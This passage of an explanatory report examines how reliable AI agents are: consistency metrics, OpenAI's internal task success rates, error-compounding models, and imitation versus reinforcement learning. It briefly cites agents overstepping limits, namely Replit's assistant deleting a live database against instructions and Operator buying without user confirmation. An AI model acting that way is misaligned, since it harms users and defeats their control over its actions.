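Some dimensions improved much more than others. Calibration got noticeably better, and recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well. Many struggled more with reworded requests, even when the change was as slight as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

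Outcome consistency stayed low throughout. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across attempts but in a different order. Their use of tokens and computing power varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models may know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between attempts.

### Why accuracy can rise faster than reliability

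Part of the lag may come from how the study defines consistency. A task that an agent always fails contributes 1 to its outcome consistency. If a better model solves the task three times out of five, accuracy rises but the contribution falls to 0.04. It returns to 1 only when a later model succeeds every time. As successive models gradually master a set of tasks, their consistency scores can therefore fall before they rise.

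The Brier score behaves similarly. An agent that always fails, and predicts each failure with full confidence, scores 1. An agent that passes half the time scores at most 0.75 if its confidence doesn't distinguish the successful attempts from the failed ones.

This effect is real but limited, because outcome consistency makes up only a third of the consistency score and so a ninth of overall reliability. GAIA's three difficulty levels also offer a partial check. If agents were least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty, the scores should dip at the second level, but for most models consistency either rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. Perhaps three levels cover only one side of the dip for any given model. The low scores still reflect a practical problem, since a user can plan around a task that an agent never completes more easily than one it completes three times out of five.

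An agent with high enough accuracy would also be consistent. With a 99% chance of success on every task, for example, its outcome consistency would be 0.98², or 0.96. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that enough accuracy would make the distinction between the two unimportant. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put the necessary accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

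The study also admits that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in three years. It rejects that projection because it expects every tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. That expectation is plausible, but the study does not test it.

The earlier version covered 14 models and reported outcome consistency of between 30% and 75%. Readers found a mistake in that calculation, according to the published paper, so the exact range may have changed. Both versions have other limits. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The cleaned τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents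 look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

### Repeated attempts by a newer model

The Princeton study does not include Claude Opus 5, but the model's pass^20 of 47.5% on the office tasks of Li and colleagues puts a lower limit on its outcome consistency on those tasks. The tasks it always completed contribute 0.475. The remaining tasks, on which it averaged about 36%, contribute at least 0.525 × (2 × 0.36 − 1)², or 0.04, so the total is at least 0.51. The true value would be much higher if the model nearly always failed some of the remaining tasks and nearly always passed the rest.

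A task that the agent fails 20 times out of 20 lowers pass^20 but raises outcome consistency, so the two measures suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds alone needs pass^k, because an agent that fails consistently doesn't help customers. Outcome consistency is more useful for deciding how to divide tasks between the agent and people.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

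In ordinary work, people rarely give an agent the same task 20 times, so companies can usually report only a success rate over many different tasks. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which tracks how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI reports large gains over seven months:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
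|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate for the longer tasks also went from a little over half the rate for the shorter ones in March to about three quarters of it by October.

Nobody sets these tasks as a test, so OpenAI has to estimate whether each one succeeded. In September, OpenAI explained that it used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that judges outcomes. It included only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. It also estimated the length of each task, measured by how long a person would need. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the November post uses an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

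Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can distort the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear tasks may well be the messiest ones, on which agents would probably do worse.

The September and November posts also use different standards for success. In the September post, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had to correct the agent along the way. The post reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The November post describes its headline figures as work that agents complete on their own, which is a stricter standard.

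The table below gives success rates by kind of work. The figures come from OpenAI's November post and two news reports on it, the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, measured from August to October, and may overlap with the narrower ones.

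| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

With differences this large, the average success rate can change when researchers delegate different work, even if the agents stay the same. An agent that spends half its time monitoring training runs and half writing inference code would succeed at 52% of its tasks. If monitoring fell to a fifth of its time, and inference code took up the rest, the rate would fall to 36%.

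OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement since March, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Success rates would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more suitable tasks. But changes in delegation could also hide some improvement if researchers came to trust agents and gave them harder tasks, and the September post did find that people were delegating more high-level and longer work.

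### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam thinks such data show that the popular charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. He estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time take about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. For the OpenAI estimate, he raised the company's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

Naam compares these lengths with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models that METR has measured, five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Extending that relationship to newer models gives horizons of about nine hours, 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI, and about six hours, 41 times as long as the one at Google. He adds that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the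 benchmarks or the best-known forecasts implied.

Several things other than weak agents could produce a gap of that size. One is that OpenAI and METR may measure task length by the working time of different people. A specialist may work ten times as fast as the people METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, that difference would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Naam argues that this is too small to explain the whole gap, and he is right, but it could explain much of it.

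Another part of the gap comes from extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on his version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. The remaining factor of about two depends on whether the relationship with the index still holds for models that METR has not measured.

The choice of 80% matters even more for the claim about growth. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's published success rates by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. This is a crude calculation from two points, but it gives a useful comparison:

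| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | about 19 months |

In the same data, growth is rapid at 50% and very slow at 80%. The October value at 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, since he adjusts for bad requests and this calculation does not. That value is also far below two hours, where OpenAI's shorter group begins, so it depends almost entirely on the slope between two estimates.

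Impossible requests have a large effect at this end of the curve. If one request in five were too vague or broken for anyone to complete, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. If one in ten were, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80%, and excluding the impossible ones would raise the October value from 16 minutes to 26. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Naam's adjustment for them is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how common they are.

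The period he chose is also short. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would double only slightly more than once between June and October, and a modest shift towards harder tasks could hide most of that increase. OpenAI restricted its research environments after a security incident in July, which may have changed the work researchers gave to agents.

Even so, much of Naam's argument holds. At the easier 50% level, the calculation above gives a little over two hours, while Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's index gave 30 to 40, which is 14 to 18 times as long. The speed of specialists could explain most of that gap, but probably not all of it. Ordinary work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, and Lee adds that its goals can change along the way and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. The evidence that real-world progress is slow is much weaker, because success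 on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Using an agent that often fails

OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents that fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In an internal poll that Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

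Delegating a task to an agent can save time even if the agent fails more than half the time. As a rough calculation, suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. With a 46% success rate, the researcher spends half an hour on every task and another three hours on the 54% that fail, an average of about 2 hours 7 minutes. Delegating saves time as long as explaining and checking take less than 46% of three hours, or about 1 hour 23 minutes. The researcher can also run several agents at once.

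The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. An agent's own confidence probably doesn't help much in spotting failures, since on GAIA it only weakly distinguished them from successes.

Checking also lets people benefit from an agent's occasional good ideas. One researcher on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra told the company that the main idea in their part of the project was their own, but that it worked well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a change. Codex could have made several useless suggestions first without doing much harm, because the researcher decided which one to try.

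Without such a check, one failure can outweigh the benefits of many successes. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

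Going by the Princeton tests, the office tasks and OpenAI's figures, agents in late 2026 do the following:

- Dependably, or close to it: carry on after a tool fails or a data format changes. They also monitor training runs successfully about four times out of five.
- Sometimes: complete office tasks under company rules, analyse data and experiments, and finish research tasks that would take a person between two and eight hours.
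- Rarely: write inference code or build training environments without help, which they manage less than a third of the time, or supply the central idea for a new model.

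## How small errors build up over a long task

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a single mistake ruins a task, it will finish only about half of the tasks that need 69 steps. This arithmetic is a common explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks, but its assumptions about errors don't always hold.

### The simplest model

Let p be the probability that an agent gets one step right. The model assumes that p is the same at every step, that the result of one step has no effect on the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of completing a task of n steps is p^n. To find the longest task that the agent can complete at a success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

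n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

In the SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, an average attempt takes 64 turns. If each turn were one step, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete 53% of tasks of that length, and an agent with 99.9% accuracy would complete 94%.

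Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, applies this formula to models that produce text one token at a time. In posts copied on the wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defines e as the probability that a token takes an answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He argues that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that the solution is a model that does not generate text token by token. In September 2025 he was still calling token-by-token models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

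*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue for optimism. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, and a further quarter of a percentage point doubles it again. The length of task an agent can complete could therefore grow exponentially while gains on single-step tests look small and shrinking. This assumes that developers can keep halving the error rate, and the formula is not evidence that they can.

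*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

The formula is especially doubtful when applied to single tokens. The SWE-bench attempts averaged 131,000 tokens, so to complete half of them without repairing any errors, a model could make at most one error in about 189,000 tokens. More likely, most wrong tokens do little harm. For example, a mistyped command usually produces an error message, and the agent loses one turn.

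### A constant failure rate per minute

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by using time. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like radioactive decay, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life:

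success rate = 2^(−t / half-life)

Here t is the time a person would need to complete the task. An agent with a half-life of one day would complete half of one-day tasks but only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it would have to get through both days without a fatal mistake.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)). METR measured lower ratios, 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5. The first difference could be noise, as Ord points out, but the second is large. Success rates on METR's tasks seem to start falling earlier than the model predicts and then fall more slowly.

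OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks also show success falling more slowly than it would under a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they would have succeeded at about 21% of tasks twice as long. OpenAI reported 35%. This is only a rough comparison, because researchers may be more selective about which longer tasks they delegate.

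In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

success rate = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is within the range of METR's ratios. The 99% horizon from this curve is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's own curve, although both curves fit the data about equally well.

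A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more dependable after the early part of a task. It could also appear if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Its failure rate is constant on each task, but across all tasks its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 45 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, which makes the overall failure rate seem to fall.

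*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated attempts to try to separate them. If the failure rate on a task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a similar two-hour task. If it is more likely to succeed twice at the one-hour task, the second hour of the two-hour task must be riskier than the first.

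Zhao finds no evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall during a task. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the results suggest that they rise. In the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty, which cannot be confirmed from the data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, so its results need independent checking.

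METR's data are not enough to settle the question because they do not include the same task at several lengths. In experiments with artificial tasks, researchers can control the length directly.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and instructed them to answer directly, without reasoning first.

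All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its attempts. Under the p^n model, a 50% horizon of 15 steps means an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step. The first turn is a little easier because the total starts at zero, so near-perfect accuracy on it doesn't show that a model can add reliably. Larger models completed many more turns without an error than smaller ones, even when both did equally well on the first turn.

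The researchers also measured whether each turn's addition was correct, whether or not the total was already wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on. One possible reason was that the context grew longer. Another was that the models' earlier mistakes made new ones more likely, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Adding errors lowered it further. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also finds that an error at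 one step raises the chance of an error at the next.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B completed so few attempts, because it begins only after an error, and a single error already made an attempt count as a failure. It matters when an agent can still recover from an error, because it makes further mistakes more likely before the agent does so.

The same effect may occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are subjective because it is often unclear whether a particular step was correct.

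### Models that reason before answering

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition in this test. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that removing earlier reasoning from the context, as the harness did, may have encouraged the models to work through each turn independently. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and hiding old turns helped models without reasoning too.

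Reasoning also increased the number of additions that a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the largest models failed when asked to add more than six numbers. With it, these models could add the following numbers of terms while giving the right total at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

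In the p^n model, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in about 1,900. Both results are from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The results show how much reasoning helped on this task, but they are weak evidence about the limits of current agents.

Later work on other tasks suggests that reasoning reduces the influence of earlier mistakes but does not always remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, each with an incorrect draft solution, and told them to check the draft before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 65% to 41% for Qwen3-32B and from 52% to 18% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the same problems and by about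 six points at most on three other competition sets.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were still structured like the incorrect draft. A model can ignore its old totals and add up the numbers again, whereas the approach in a draft proof or program may be harder to set aside. This could explain why Qwen3 resisted errors in the running sum but not in these problems.

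### What repair changes

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm. Only the unrepaired errors ruin the task, so the chance of completing n steps is:

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the results are:

| Errors repaired | Success on a 100-step task | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
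| None | 37% | 69 |
| 50% | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Repairs add few steps when errors are rare. If each repair takes five steps, an agent that makes one error per 100 steps needs about 5% more steps.

Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors, but breaks 1% of its correct steps while checking. The chance that a step ends up wrong is then 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. The agent completes 33% of 100-step tasks, fewer than it would without checking.

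Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total on every turn. Gemma3 models improved at first, but they used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved, partly because they made mistakes in the checks.

How quickly an agent repairs a mistake also matters. If it takes ten steps to notice the mistake and its error rate stays at 1%, the chance of making at least one more error in those steps is about 10%. If self-conditioning raises the rate to 5%, the chance is about 40%.

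A mistake can also persist without causing any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a numbered ledger with reasoning switched off. In the basic version of the task, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one earlier count. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 20 steps later. It correctly added one at each step, so every count remained 10 too high.

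When each later message included the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The model could use a correction but did not find one by itself. Coding agents often get this kind of help from a failed test or an error message. An agent that misunderstands a customer's request may get no such help until the work is finished.

People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes than the agents of early 2025 were. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their chance of failing in each hour had stayed constant, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggests that better error correction may explain this, although a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

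Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared transcripts from an early GPT-4 model with those of a later one. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating an action that had already failed.

Ordinary language-model training gives little direct practice in this skill. Next-word prediction rewards plausible continuations, and after several wrong answers, another wrong answer may be plausible. Imitation training uses recorded good examples, which may contain few mistakes and almost certainly not the ones the model would make. A model may also fail to use abilities it already has. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of two models' reasoning improved their answers to olympiad problems.

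Developers can train models directly to correct their mistakes. Cheng and colleagues used imitation to teach models to start over after judging a draft to be wrong, which recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy. RL offers broader practice, because the model's own attempts contain its mistakes, and an attempt that recovers from one can still earn full reward. But when the whole attempt receives a single score, GRPO makes the mistake more likely as well as the correction.

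## Why reinforcement learning is seen as necessary, and what it adds

A model trained to imitate good examples will make mistakes that rarely appear in those examples, and these mistakes lead it into situations its training didn't cover. Robotics researchers analysed this problem long before language-model agents existed, and their result is still the main theoretical argument for training agents on their own attempts.

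### Errors that grow with the square of task length

A model that learns to steer by copying a good driver gets few examples of a car drifting off the road, because a good driver rarely drifts. When the model drifts a little, it hasn't learned to steer back, so it drifts further.

Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the chance that the model makes a mistake on a step, measured in the situations that the expert met. Each step costs at most one point. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by two of them. The expected cost of the copying model exceeds the expert's by at most:

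T²ε

A task with T steps gives T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T later steps. The error rate ε covers only situations the expert encounters, so the rate anywhere else could be as high as 100%.

If the model instead has an error rate of ε in the situations that its own actions lead to, the bound falls to:

uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover from the mistake within a few steps.

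Suppose ε is 0.1%. The table compares a model that gets every step wrong after its first mistake with one whose mistakes cost five steps each:

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2.0 |

Doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the wrong steps in the middle column but only doubles them in the right-hand one.

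These figures count wrong steps, not failed tasks. If a single mistake is enough to fail, the chance of failure is at most Tε in both cases, or 10% for 100 steps. The advantage of training on the model's own situations therefore depends on mistakes being repairable, and even an expert can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that u can grow in proportion to T when mistakes can't be repaired.

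Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gives the model practice in its own situations:

1. Train a model to copy recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model attempt the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new model on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

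The expert can choose some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor model would otherwise end up in situations that a better one will never encounter. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

### When imitation copes with long tasks

The square law treats ε as fixed while T grows. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out that a demonstration of a longer task also contains more steps to learn from. They instead ask how the total error depends on the number of demonstrations.

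Their analysis counts the attempts in which the model departs, at any step, from what the expert would do. If that happens in 5% of attempts, the model acts exactly like the expert in the other 95%, so it loses at most 5% of the total reward, however long the task is. The expert's path and the model's path are identical up to the first departure, so the rate of departures is the same along either one. The calculation therefore doesn't have to account separately for unfamiliar situations.

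For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, imitation with the usual next-token objective falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most:

8R × ln(2N / δ) / n

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, N is the number of policies that training chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task, T, does not appear in the bound. If an attempt earns one point for success and nothing otherwise, R is 1 and the bound is the same for 10 steps as for 1,000. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T, and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

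The earlier example shows how both results can be true. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model departs from the expert in about 9.5% of 100-step attempts. If doubling the length of the demonstrations halves that rate, the model also departs from the expert in about 9.5% of 200-step attempts.

Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on plain imitation in every case. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the imitators did worse as sequences got longer, because the expert had to be more complex.

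The conditions are demanding, however. The demonstrations must be as long as the task, and the model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The imitators in the experiments had the same architecture as the experts they copied. A small model that copies a much larger one, or any model that copies a person who knows things missing from the text, may not meet the second condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that next-token prediction can then multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows in proportion to task length. It also suggests that no efficient change to the objective would do much better in the worst case.

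Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which interaction helps a lot. The expert's opening step is very complicated, but a mistake in it is easy to correct on the next step. A model that learns from recordings needs many of them to copy the opening step, while a model that can ask about its own mistakes needs only a few attempts, because it can get the opening step wrong and learn the correction. They call the example contrived, but programming often has this structure, since fixing code after a failed test can be much easier than writing it correctly the first time.

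### Imitation tested at different lengths

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, measured how far imitation of short tasks carries over to longer ones. Their tasks consist of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step the model sees the tables produced so far and two candidate operations, and it has to call the one that comes next. A wrong call uses up part of a budget of two calls per operation but leaves the tables unchanged. These are the numbers of tasks completed out of 20:

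| Model and training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, no training on these tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion, imitation of 4-step tasks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion, imitation at the tested length | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 8 billion, imitation at the tested length | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The model that had perfectly learned 4-step tasks completed a quarter of the 8-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Another test suggests that it failed because longer tasks differed from those it had learned, rather than because early mistakes led to later ones, as Ross and colleagues describe. The researchers restored the correct tables before every decision, so that earlier mistakes could not affect later choices. On the later steps of 16-step tasks, the model still chose the right operation only 50.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

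The way the harness displayed the tables had a large effect. When it showed the contents of only the tables needed for the next operation, the same model completed 18 of the twenty 16-step tasks. That display also hinted at the right answer, so the gain did not come only from removing clutter. Adding an explicit hint to the full display raised completions from 0 to only 7 out of 20.

Models trained to imitate correct actions could sometimes still recover from a mistake. In another test, the researchers inserted a wrong call after the 8-billion-parameter model had taken four correct steps. The version trained on the full display then completed all 50 tasks without another rejected call. The mistake was easy to recover from because it damaged nothing.

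A less artificial experiment gives more support to the classical argument. Nie and colleagues trained a larger model on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments described in text. Adding longer demonstrations raised the model's agreement with the reference actions from 70% to 82% in situations the expert had reached. But when the model attempted tasks itself, and so faced situations created by its own earlier actions, completions fell from 46 to 27 out of 90.

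Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied how much of each demonstration the model copied. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 recordings of a stronger model working in a command-line terminal, cut off at different lengths, and then gave it eight attempts at each task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench:

| Tokens kept per recording | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved 8 times out of 8 | Training time |
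|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 2 | 10 h |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 5 | 22 h |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 6 | 35 h |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 4 | 51 h |

When trained on the shortest recordings, the agent tended to stop too early, which the researchers call under-persistence. When trained on the longest, it tended to continue unnecessarily, or over-persist, and its successful attempts took 12.7 turns on average, compared with 10.8 at the 12,288-token cutoff. The number of successful attempts in which the agent recovered from a failure rose from 61 with the shortest recordings to 83 with the longest. Imitation can therefore teach recovery if the recordings are long enough to include it.

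Extending only selected recordings helped more than extending all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained on the opening 8,192 tokens of every recording. They then extended training to 16,384 tokens, using only the three quarters of the long recordings whose later parts already had the highest probability under the model. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved at least six times out of eight rose from 9 to 14. The reported margins of error come from repeated evaluations of the same trained models, so small differences between cutoffs may partly reflect luck in training.

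### A score in place of an expert

Ross and colleagues' argument is a reason to train a model in the situations its own actions lead to, which RL does, but it is not a reason to choose RL over other methods that do the same. DAgger gives the model the right action at every step, whereas RL with an outcome reward gives it one score at the end. When an expert is available, its corrections therefore contain much more information than the score. Nie and colleagues mention that Lauffer and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language-model agents by having an expert continue from points the student model had reached.

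RL needs only a way to score the result, so it can be used when no expert is available to correct the model's attempts. A developer training a small model can get corrections from a larger one, but a developer training the most capable model in the world has no better model to use, and people would have to read and correct attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RL should help at all when its scores come from a reward model trained on examples of human preferences. All of the reward model's information about preferences comes from those examples, and attempts sampled from the model being trained add none, so in principle training on the examples directly should work at least as well. Of the explanations they test, they find most support for the idea that, for many tasks, a simple rule can recognise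 a good answer even though producing one is hard. RL can learn this rule from the examples and then search only among policies that do well by it.

A few lines of code can test for the date bug from the beginning of this report by loading an empty date field and checking that the program still runs, but finding the fault may take dozens of steps. On this account, RL should help most with tasks where judging the work is much easier than doing it, and less where the two are about equally hard.

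### Imitation and RL on unfamiliar tasks

An agent in ordinary use will meet tasks that differ from those it was trained on. A common view is that imitation memorises and RL generalises, a phrase that comes from experiments by Chu and colleagues (2025). *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) recounts how they compared the two methods on an arithmetic card game and on navigation in real-world settings. Models trained by imitation struggled when the tests differed from the training data, while models trained by RL coped better. The same paper reports a similar result for medical multiple-choice questions, where RL was 8 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar data.

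*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) questions how general this pattern is. Chu and colleagues trained their imitating models without long worked reasoning, and the imitating models in another well-known comparison were trained only briefly. The poor generalisation in those experiments might therefore come more from weak imitation training than from imitation itself.

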